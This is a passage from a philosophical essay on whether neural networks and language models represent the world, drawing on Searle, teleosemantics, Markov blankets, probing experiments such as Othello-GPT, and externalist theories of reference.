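In the review *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classifies papers about neural networks using positions from the philosophy of science. *Structural realism* says that structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. *Structural idealism* says that people construct structures and impose them on experience to organise it and make predictions. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealist and none as structural realist, and concluded that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools for constructing useful representations.

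The review covers only five papers. Culcu chose them from an initial 27, partly for lack of time and partly because a non-specialist could follow them. Nobody else checked the classifications. Culcu acknowledges these limits and says the main aim was to demonstrate a method.

The method is also doubtful. It counts words such as "construct", "design" and "build" as evidence that researchers think they impose structure, and words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as evidence that they think they discover it. But engineers do build networks, and people build thermometers without thinking that they impose the temperature. Culcu's main example is a 2016 paper in which Zachary Lipton says that people want to interpret models because formal training goals leave out things they care about. This is a claim about what people want from explanations, and someone who agrees with it can be a realist about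 everything the models represent.

A network's representations depend on its architecture, data and training, but this does not imply idealism about the things they represent. "Structure" can mean the structure of a representation or the structure of what it represents. A mapmaker who chooses the Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as large as Africa on the map without changing Greenland itself.

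Some researchers have made the opposite inference, from vehicles to the nature of reality. They found that different models' activations become more alike as the models improve, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying world. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between activations does not establish what any of them represent.

### Whether representation needs awareness

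So far we have assumed that a network can represent things. Moore gives us a reason to doubt this, since he thought that awareness distinguishes a sensation *of* blue from a blue bead. If a network isn't aware of anything, its activations may be like the bead's colour. They might vary with what is happening outside the network, but they would not be about anything.

The philosopher John Searle held a view of this kind. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers look like a Chinese speaker's, but the person does not understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought a computer's states, like words on paper, are about things only because people interpret them that way. He later argued that a state can be about something in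 its own right only if it is conscious or could become so. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, likewise hold that the most basic kind of aboutness comes from what it is like to have an experience.

Other philosophers explain representation without mentioning consciousness. A horse in bad light may cause the state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog. We want to say that the state then *misrepresents* the horse as a dog, which we couldn't say if a state simply represented whatever caused it. According to Landau and Keren, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan account for misrepresentation by appealing to function. A state represents dogs if its function is to indicate dogs or help the system respond to them, and it can fail to perform that function. On Millikan's classical view, functions come from evolutionary history, which a language model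 does not have. Nicholas Shea allows them to come from learning and design as well, so a trained network could have states with the right kind of function.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws on this tradition. He says that a state of a system represents something if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing.
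2. The system can use this information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave in ways that are related to the thing and that hold up when circumstances vary slightly.
4. The state plays a causal role in producing this behaviour.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map only to soak up spilled milk is not using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards ink depends on the map. Yetman says that representations need not be conscious.

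Experiments like ROME provide some evidence that networks meet these conditions. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to associate Pierre Curie with medicine, the model also changed other things it wrote about him to fit. But edits sometimes fail to change related answers, which is evidence that such representations can be shallow. Yetman concludes that representations partly explain how language models behave, but he does not try to settle whether they represent the world or only features of text, or whether they amount to knowledge.

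In a broader survey, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, drawn from different theories. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information, affect its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. This does not answer Searle, because the theories they chose explain representation by physical processes. They say it is difficult to tell whether AI systems could have the experiences that other theories require. They also distinguish representing from having a mind in the full sense. Beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models have these inconclusive.

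*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) separates three things that people call representation, and even the most demanding of them does not require consciousness. Smoke carries *natural information* about fire because the two occur together. A network's activations are *statistical encodings* that compress patterns in its training data. A *content-manipulable representation* must be directed at something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it must be capable of being wrong by the system's own standards, not only by an observer's.

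Wu doubts that language models have clearly reached this level. Slocum and colleagues found that the model that used an inverse cube law of gravity also identified that law as false. This might count as the model being wrong by its own standards, but it might simply have had two inconsistent habits.

If Searle is right and language models are not conscious, their weights and activations are only physical parts of them and do not represent the Eiffel Tower in their own right. The model then represents no fact that could be internal to it, and the question of where the fact is arises only for the people who interpret the model. If Shea is right, the model may represent the fact itself. The vehicles of that representation, its weights and activations, are still physical parts of the model, and whether they are also mental depends on what else a mind requires. On either view, the tower's being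 in Paris is neither a physical part of the model nor something mental. A conscious model might have mental vehicles, but it would then be in the same position as a person who thinks about the tower.

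## Whether a network represents the world or only its inputs

GPT-2 has never had any contact with the Eiffel Tower. In training it received only text, in the form of vectors, and it has received nothing else since. So someone could accept that a representation is distinct from what it represents, but deny that GPT-2 represents the tower. The argument would be:

1. A network receives things only as encoded inputs, such as vectors for words or pixels.
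2. A system that receives something only as an encoded input represents the input, not the thing.
3. So a network represents only its inputs.

The first premise is true. The second resembles Stove's "Gem", because it moves from a truism about how a system gets information to a conclusion about what that information can be about. It would also apply to people, whose brains receive signals from the eyes and ears, not external objects themselves. Someone who hears over the telephone that their house is on fire receives only sounds but learns about the house. The second premise therefore needs an argument, and one possible argument comes from a mathematical theory of the brain.

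### The Markov blanket

According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, then reduces the errors by revising its model of the world or by acting. Hohwy points out in *The self-evidencing brain* that the brain can only compare the input it predicted with the input it gets, and cannot check its model against the world directly. He concludes that the mind is "inferentially secluded from the world".

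In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), Hohwy describes the boundary as a *Markov blanket*. Picture a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The blanket of any item in it consists of the item's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For a brain, the blanket consists of the states of the sense organs and the states that drive action. If *m* is the state inside, *x* the state outside and *b* the state of the blanket, then

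P(*m*, *x* | *b*) = P(*m* | *b*) P(*x* | *b*).

Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent, so we can't learn anything more about one by finding out more about the other.

The inside is independent of the outside only for someone who already knows the state of the blanket. Suppose that a sensor reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right 90% of the time, and that a network's inner state copies the sensor. The sensor is then the blanket. Anyone who has read the sensor learns nothing more about the coin from the inner state. But for someone who sees only the inner state, the probability of heads goes from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Their uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the inner state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

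Because of the blanket, the inner state cannot carry more information about the coin than the sensor does. It also carries a full bit about the sensor, which suggests that it really represents the sensor. But suppose the network has three such sensors, with independent errors, and its inner state is "heads" when at least two of them read heads. This state matches the coin about 97% of the time, but any one sensor only 91%. One could still say that it represents the majority of the sensors, which it always matches. However, the only reason to compute the majority is that it is a better guide to the coin than any single sensor.

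Hohwy is concerned with scepticism and does not conclude that the brain represents only its inputs. If an evil demon fed someone exactly the sensory input they now get from trains and houses, their brain would be in the same states and they could not tell the difference. Hohwy says these states would then all be *misrepresentations*. A state that represented only sensory input would be accurate whether a train or a demon had caused that input. So his argument threatens our justification for believing in trains, but it assumes that our brain states are about trains.

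Markov blankets are also too common to mark the limit of what a system can represent. Clark replies to Hohwy in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the mathematics "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". In a language model, for example, layer 20's activations depend on the prompt only through layer 19's. If a blanket stopped a system from representing anything beyond it, layer 20 would represent only layer 19, and most of the network would not even represent its inputs.

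Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two things called Markov blankets. A *Pearl blanket*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for making inferences within a statistical model. A *Friston blanket*, named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. Pearl blankets can support few philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets require strong assumptions, and Bruineberg and colleagues say that arguments using them depend mostly on added premises and little on the mathematics. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose replacing this sharp division with a continuum. But representation is not part of the definition of a Markov blanket, so on either view the claim that a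 network represents only its inputs needs a further premise.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version of the argument for text in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is good at spotting patterns taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. When A sends the word "coconut", A means coconuts, but the octopus has never come across one and has no way to connect the signal with it. Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

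Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes their prediction that a system trained only on the form of language "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They expected the octopus to give itself away if A asked, for instance, how to build a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The prediction now looks wrong, but the claim about meaning could still be true. Even if A never found the octopus out, we could still ask whether its signals were about coconuts.

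Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment applies directly to GPT-2 and other models that have handled only text. Many current systems also take in images, search the web and run programs, so some of their inputs depend on how things are at the time. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of the robot's movements together. Training favours inner states that help such a robot act successfully. The octopus would be a much weaker example for Bender and Koller if it could leave the water and pick coconuts.

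Giving a network images does not by itself answer the general argument, though, because the network also receives pictures as numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model that only learns to match pictures with their captions represents anything beyond the pictures and captions. They also describe SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. The developers did not train the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so having a body did not change what the model's states were about.

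Chalmers mentions that text might be treated as a kind of sensory input, but his main argument is that thinking does not require senses. We can conceive of a being without senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. If such a being is possible, a lack of senses does not prevent a machine from thinking. It is less clear that the being could think about physical objects such as coconuts.

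### Structural correspondence and Newman's objection

Another reply to Bender and Koller is that the octopus could come to represent the islands by learning a structure that mirrors theirs. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping *f* from inner states to outer things that preserves relations: some relation *R* holds between inner states *a* and *b* exactly when some relation *S* holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). *R* and *S* can be different kinds of relation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of *place cells* in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of shared activity corresponds to the pattern of distances between places. According to several models of rat route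 planning, the brain uses the pattern of activity to find the shortest way to a goal.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928. Suppose a network has three inner states, ordered from low to high. We can pair them with any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and Napoleon. We can then define a relation that holds from the teapot to the Moon, from the Moon to Napoleon, and from the teapot to Napoleon, and in no other case. The order of the inner states corresponds perfectly to this relation, and the correspondence requires only that there be three things. Newman was responding to Russell, who had claimed that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure. Newman argued that we would then know only how many things the world contains, and Russell conceded the point.

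We can rule out the teapot by allowing only relations that hold independently of the pairing, such as distance or order in time. But correspondences are still easy to find. Williams notes that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and this would not mean that the frog represents the asteroids.

Researchers who study neural networks often use a *probe*, a simple program fitted to predict some outside quantity from a network's activations. If they fit a linear probe to 1,000 cities, using 4,096 activations for each city, the probe can usually reproduce the cities' coordinates exactly. It could do the same if someone had shuffled the coordinates at random, so researchers test the probe on cities they left out of the fitting.

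Most defenders of structural correspondence add that the system has to *exploit* the correspondence, and Williams divides this condition into two parts. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among the inner states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, for instance, but no process in the brain responds to those differences, so the colours represent nothing. Second, its success at some task must depend on how well the inner structure matches the outer one. This excludes the asteroids, which have no bearing on whether a frog catches flies.

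### Colours, places and dates

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) prompts that mentioned colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and measured how similar the resulting activations were. They compared these similarities with distances in CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates so that colours that look alike are close together. Williams describes the match as modest but statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues also found that warm colours matched better than cool ones, and that part of the variation came from how people use the words, such as how often a colour term appears in fixed phrases.

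In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did a similar experiment with places and dates. They gave pretrained Llama 2 and Pythia models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and fitted linear probes to the activations. For the largest Llama 2 model, a probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places around the world that were not in the fitting data. When they left entire countries out of the fitting data, the probes did worse, tending to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. This suggests that the model contained a rough map, and that the probe had to learn how to convert it into degrees.

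Williams warns that a match between a model's activations and the structure of colours might be a side effect. People mention "turquoise" and "navy" in contexts that partly reflect how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words resemble the structure of colours. A model that succeeded by matching the word statistics would therefore match the colours too, even though the match with the colours would not explain its success. A probe cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only what researchers can work out from the activations. To find out what the network uses, they have to change the activations and see what happens.

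### What the network uses

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 20 million computer-generated games to predict the next move from the earlier ones, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Only about 0.01% of its top-ranked moves were illegal. Using non-linear probes on the network's activations, they could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, but linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time.

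Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the network tracks which discs are "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black and white. A linear probe can read this easily.

Both groups also altered the network's representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by more than 2.5 moves on average before they intervened, and by about 0.1 afterwards. So the network uses the board states that the probes had found.

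Othello is a special case, however, because the list of moves in a game determines the position on the board, and the computer-generated games were never played on a physical board. Someone who thinks that networks represent only their inputs could therefore say that this network represents a complicated property of its input.

By contrast, the words "What is the capital of Poland?" do not determine the answer. Williams discusses an experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answer such questions partly by adding a vector to their activations. When the researchers took this vector from the step that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in other contexts, it also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often the vector only moved the right capital up the model's list of likely words, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment still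 suggests that the models' processing is sensitive to at least one relation among their inner states.

Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two models, then pushed the activations for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the values that matched its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying which country the city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams thinks this is the right sort of experiment but points out that Chen and colleagues did not also vary how well the activations matched the statistics of place names, which might have mattered more than the match to true position.

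Results from 2025 suggest that a network may use less of the world's structure than we would expect from its performance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it became good at predicting the planets' next positions. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They also trained Othello networks to report the position on the board. The networks often reported a wrong position that allowed the same legal moves as the real one, as if they had grouped together positions with the same moves. If so, their representations are coarser than the board itself, though still about the game.

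### Whether training can make a state about the world

Williams suggests an experiment to test whether a model represents facts or word statistics. Writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the most common pairings, and see which change makes the model more successful.

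To interpret the result, we need to know what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people usually write. Williams takes the standard of success from the training that produced the behaviour. Training a model to predict text rewards likely words, even when the resulting statement is false. Later training often uses human ratings of whether answers are helpful and honest, so it rewards true answers partly because they are true. Chen and colleagues scored their models on geographical accuracy, although those models had only learned to predict text.

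A model that only predicts text might still represent the facts to make its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes. Or it might rely only on word statistics. Williams concludes that dealing only with text does not prevent a model from representing the world, but that nobody has yet done the experiments needed to show that models do.

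Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident. They call the question of how a network's vectors could be about the world, independently of anyone's interpretation, the *vector grounding problem*. Drawing on theories of representation that appeal to function, they propose that an inner state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
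2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information, which gives it the function of doing so.

They argue that text meets the first condition because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Williams sees a difficulty because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, which weakens the link between a word appearing and the thing being present.

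For the second condition, they rely mainly on training from human preferences. Evaluators compare two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. If the evaluators prefer accurate answers, training preserves inner states that carry information about the facts, much as evolution preserved hearts because they pump blood. More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can be enough to meet the condition in limited domains such as Othello. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so tracking the situation is often more efficient than memorising the descriptions. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) makes a similar point about vision. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, and there are more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. No system could memorise a response to each, so he argues that any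 system that acts intelligently must have states that reflect the structure of the world.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively minor final stage of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Very simple organisms can have states that are about things, and an impressive system can lack them.

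Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model has only a second-hand connection to the world, through its human raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry. Nothing similar happens to a language model, which training selects for producing acceptable language. But a sniffer dog learns to detect explosives because its handler rewards it, and explosives otherwise mean nothing to the dog. So a function can come from someone else's judgement. The dog still smells the explosives itself, though, so the example doesn't show that contact with the world can also be second-hand.

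The raters create a further problem, because they can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". When their beliefs are true, it is hard to say whether training selected states for carrying information about the facts or about the raters' opinions. The problem is smaller when developers train a model with an automatic test, such as whether its code runs correctly.

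People who accept that networks have functions may still doubt that having a function is enough to make error possible. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) discuss a network that judges people's ages from photographs. If a young man paints wrinkles on his face and the network classifies him as old, they say that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly detected wrinkles. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that it has failed at what its training selected it to do. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think that having a function is not enough for representation, since intestines evolved to respond to food but do not represent it. They require a system to be able to discover its own errors, as a person who mistakes a rope for a snake can. If they are right, the network does not represent the man's age, although it still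 detects something outside itself, the wrinkles on his face.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach but thinks they make reference look too much like a single hook between a word and a thing. A model that refers to Paris has to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, relate it to other places and stay on topic throughout a conversation. Rhee argues that any reference in a language model would consist of many relations, derived from human language and spread across the model's weights and activations. An account of how text connects to the world does not yet explain how the model's vectors establish these relations.

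### If the object were only text

These objections may show that some networks do not represent coconuts, capitals or ages. In that case, a text-only model might represent only facts about text, such as that "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is". But those facts are also outside the model, since people wrote the sentences, mostly before anyone built the model, and the sentences are in books and on web servers. The model can also misrepresent these facts. It might give "Sydney" a probability of 60% after "The capital of Australia is" when writers continue with "Sydney" 20% of the time. The model then contains an inaccurate estimate of what writers do, not the writers' habit itself.

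The words of a prompt are likewise distinct from the activations they produce, and they can exist outside the computer. If "inputs" means the vectors that encode the prompt, which are inside the computer, then a network that represents only its inputs represents something that is physically part of the network. But the later activations that represent a vector are distinct from that vector and can carry false information about it.

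## Content that depends on things outside the system

What a network's states represent may depend partly on the functions they acquire in training, and training involves people and texts outside the network. *Externalism* is the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. The classic arguments for it date from the 1970s and are about people.

### Names, liquids and diseases

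On an older view, which many philosophers attribute to Frege and Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, test this view with an imaginary student, Luke. All Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If the view were correct, Luke would be referring to Gödel when he said "Peano", and his claim that Peano proved the theorem would be true. But he would actually be saying something false about Peano.

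The example follows Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who overhears the name "Richard Feynman" in a market can refer to Feynman even if they cannot tell him from any other physicist. Kripke added a condition that matters for machines. People who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

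Hilary Putnam made a similar point about substances in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew what the liquid was made of, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same images, beliefs and habits. Yet when the woman on Earth said "water" she was talking about H₂O, and her double was talking about XYZ. If the woman on Earth had called a glass of XYZ "water", she would have been wrong. The two women could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but the example can use a substance that bodies do not contain instead.

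Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 to beliefs and to words that do not name a natural substance. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. The man's belief would then not be about arthritis, and it might be true, although the only difference is how other people use the word.

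The first man agrees that he was wrong about arthritis and does not claim that he meant something else. This counts against the objection that he has a private concept and is wrong only about what the word means.

Another objection is that both women on Putnam's planets mean "the clear, drinkable liquid around here", so their thoughts have the same content. They may share this kind of content, which philosophers call *narrow*. But different liquids fit that description on the two planets, so what each woman is talking about still depends partly on the outside world.

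If these arguments work, the object of a thought and part of what gives the thought its content can both be outside the thinker, but it does not follow that water is inside anyone. Donald Davidson compared such thoughts to sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical-looking burn from a lamp would not be sunburn. The sunburn is still on the skin, though, and the sun is in the sky. Likewise, the vehicle of a thought about water can be in the head even if what makes the thought about *water* is not. This differs from the extended mind, the claim that things outside the head can be parts of a mind. Externalism also differs from Berkeley's view. Berkeley thought that water depends on minds that perceive it, whereas Putnam thought that people's ability to think about water depends on water.

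Chalmers finds it very plausible that some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings, but much less plausible that all of them do. It is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for "two", "and" or "cause".

### Two models with the same weights

A network makes a better twin than a person, since its chips need not contain any water. Suppose that engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each train a language model on texts that people wrote before anyone knew what was in the rivers. The two collections match letter for letter. If *D* is the collection, *w*₀ the random starting weights and *T* the training procedure, the final weights are

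*w* = *T*(*w*₀, *D*).

If both teams use the same *w*₀ and *T*, they get the same *w*. The liquids affected the weights only through what people wrote, and both affected the writing in the same way.

Now someone fills a bottle with XYZ, tells each model how the liquid looks and tastes, and asks whether it is water. Both models run the same computation and answer yes. But if each model's words refer to the same things as its makers' words, the Earth model's answer is false and the Twin Earth model's is true.

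Chalmers describes almost the same case using "pure thinker/talkers", beings that can think and use language but have no senses beyond an input for words. If two of them were physically identical, but one was on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, the first would refer to H₂O and the second to XYZ. Such a being could also come to think about Barack Obama by reading about him, as many people have. It could not fully grasp *red*, just as a scientist who had studied colour all her life in a black-and-white room could not. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, but he sees no obvious reason why what their words refer to, if anything, could not depend on the environment in the same way.

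An engineer inspecting the weights could learn that the model relates "water" to "rain" and "thirst", which activations its answers about rivers depend on, and what changing them does. But every such test is a computation on *w* and some input, so it gives the same result on both planets. Engineers therefore cannot use these tests to determine which liquid the model's states are about or whether its answer about the bottle is true. When researchers label a component "the Golden Gate Bridge", they rely on the texts and pictures that activate it and on already knowing which bridge those are about.

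Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit-scoring network that receives about 100,000 whole numbers about a customer, Lucie, and outputs 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of *her creditworthiness*. Part of the answer is presumably that the bank trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given to earlier customers. The numbers inside the network are not enough to answer her question. If a car dealer had, by coincidence, trained a network on exactly the same numbers, but as records of the mileage and repairs of used cars, the weights would be identical and 550 would be an assessment of a car.

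Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that absurd results follow from externalist theories on which a model's words refer only after people have trained it with feedback. Suppose a model is already so good that the feedback changes none of its weights. Copies made before and after this training would be identical, yet only the later copy's words would refer. An externalist may accept this, since a forged banknote can be physically identical to a genuine one and still be worthless. But this is stranger than the result about Twin Earth, where both models refer, though to different liquids. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* goes further, holding that if a duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, it would not be stating truths.

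### Whether a model's words refer

So far we have assumed that a model's words refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen begin their case for this with ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something and the ants have not, even though he knows almost nothing about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is because his use of the name traces back to Peano through other speakers. Their key premise is that this kind of history may be enough for a word to refer. The texts that a model learns from have such histories too, whether or not the model has access to them.

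Mandelkern and Linzen answer the worry that models are too isolated from the world to refer to things in it by describing Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English from a screen that responds to his brainwaves. When Izzy writes "Peano", most people would presumably agree that he has referred to Peano. However, Izzy is a human with intentions, so the example shows only that isolation does not prevent reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even the simple intention, which small children have, to use words as other people do. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers.

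Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that language models do not need the intention that Kripke requires. He assumes that models have no mental states. In his view, Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that speakers go on using a name as others have used it, unlike the owner of the aardvark. Koch argues that training ensures this in a language model, because it makes the model use words as people used them in the training texts. After learning a name, a speaker only has to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, and a system without intentions meets this requirement automatically. Koch extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "money", which he thinks people can introduce by pointing to samples and then pass on as they pass on names.

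*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects to Koch that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. A scholar who counts how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer does not join a conversation with either of them. Koch could respond that the scholar ends up with a tally, whereas training produces a system that uses "Einstein" in the sentences where people would use it. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. It still concludes that a model's names refer, but for a different reason from Koch's. When a bank's program sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer, although no employee has him in mind, because the bank and its customers set up the system to work that way. The essay argues that a language model's names refer in a similar way, because designers built the model to produce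 true answers.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues against the premise that history is enough to explain what a word refers to. He says that to explain why one thing is so and not another, we have to cite something that distinguishes them. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ here, but it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever people used the word for H₂O. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't help much, because what chemists mean by "water" varies. For a warm bath they want any ordinary water, but for some experiments the exact mix of isotopes matters.

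This is a serious problem for anyone who wants history to explain reference completely. But language models learn words that people already use. The people who first used "water" somehow made it refer to the liquid and not to oxygen, perhaps through their intentions, and a model might inherit that reference, as a child does. Ostertag points out that for Kripke, inheriting a word also requires an intention, so the disagreement comes back to whether training can replace one. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if the models have the right intentions, or if deferring to other speakers turns out not to be essential.

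Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions matter every time someone uses a word. Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her sentence is true as her listeners interpret it, so her intention seems to have settled what "bat" meant. They argue more generally that any string of letters could mean anything under some set of conventions, and the speaker's attitudes have to connect it to one set. In their view, models lack such attitudes because a model processes only numerical codes for pieces of text, and "bat" has the same code whichever thing it means. People who read the output supply a meaning themselves, as they might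 for the ants' trail.

The point about codes is weaker than it looks. "Bat" enters the network as the same vector each time, but the layers then change this vector according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT in which the resulting vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require less than the word "intention" suggests. On their account, a speaker has an implicit intention if a thought with the right content explains what the speaker says. Researchers can look for such explanations by altering a network's activations. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some of a model's states have contents about the world, the model may have something close to implicit intentions. Otherwise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise looks secure.

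They also imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and that writes exactly the texts we write. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as ours, so they conclude that models respond to the statistics of texts and not to whether anyone could understand them. An externalist can reply that the meanings differ even though the weights are the same, as on Twin Earth. The details of the example are also hard to fill in. If "Paris" meant Oslo and no other word changed its meaning, people would be writing a great many falsehoods about Oslo.

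Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that externalism explains much of language. Causal chains suit names and perhaps words for natural kinds, but it is unclear what the history of "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and a language model has no clear location. Models also work with fragments of words (one splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness"), which need not have the histories that words have. Their deeper objection is that people, not words, refer, and that people do so using mental structures that models lack.

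The first of these points limits externalism without refuting it, since some of a model's words could refer even if "here" does not. The fragments do not seem to matter either, because a name can refer without its syllables referring to anything. The deeper objection is harder to answer. Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's false statements false, and they suggest that an AI-written summary of research on electrons is *about* electrons, although the model does not refer to them. This concedes much of what an externalist wants, since a text about electrons can be wrong about them.

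### History and internal organisation

Cappelen and Dever think this debate relies too heavily on human speakers as a model. Philosophers designed theories of reference for people, so the theories mention beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern of these theories and drop the details specific to humans. Gareth Evans, for example, held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. In the version for machines, a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training, whether or not it believes or intends anything.

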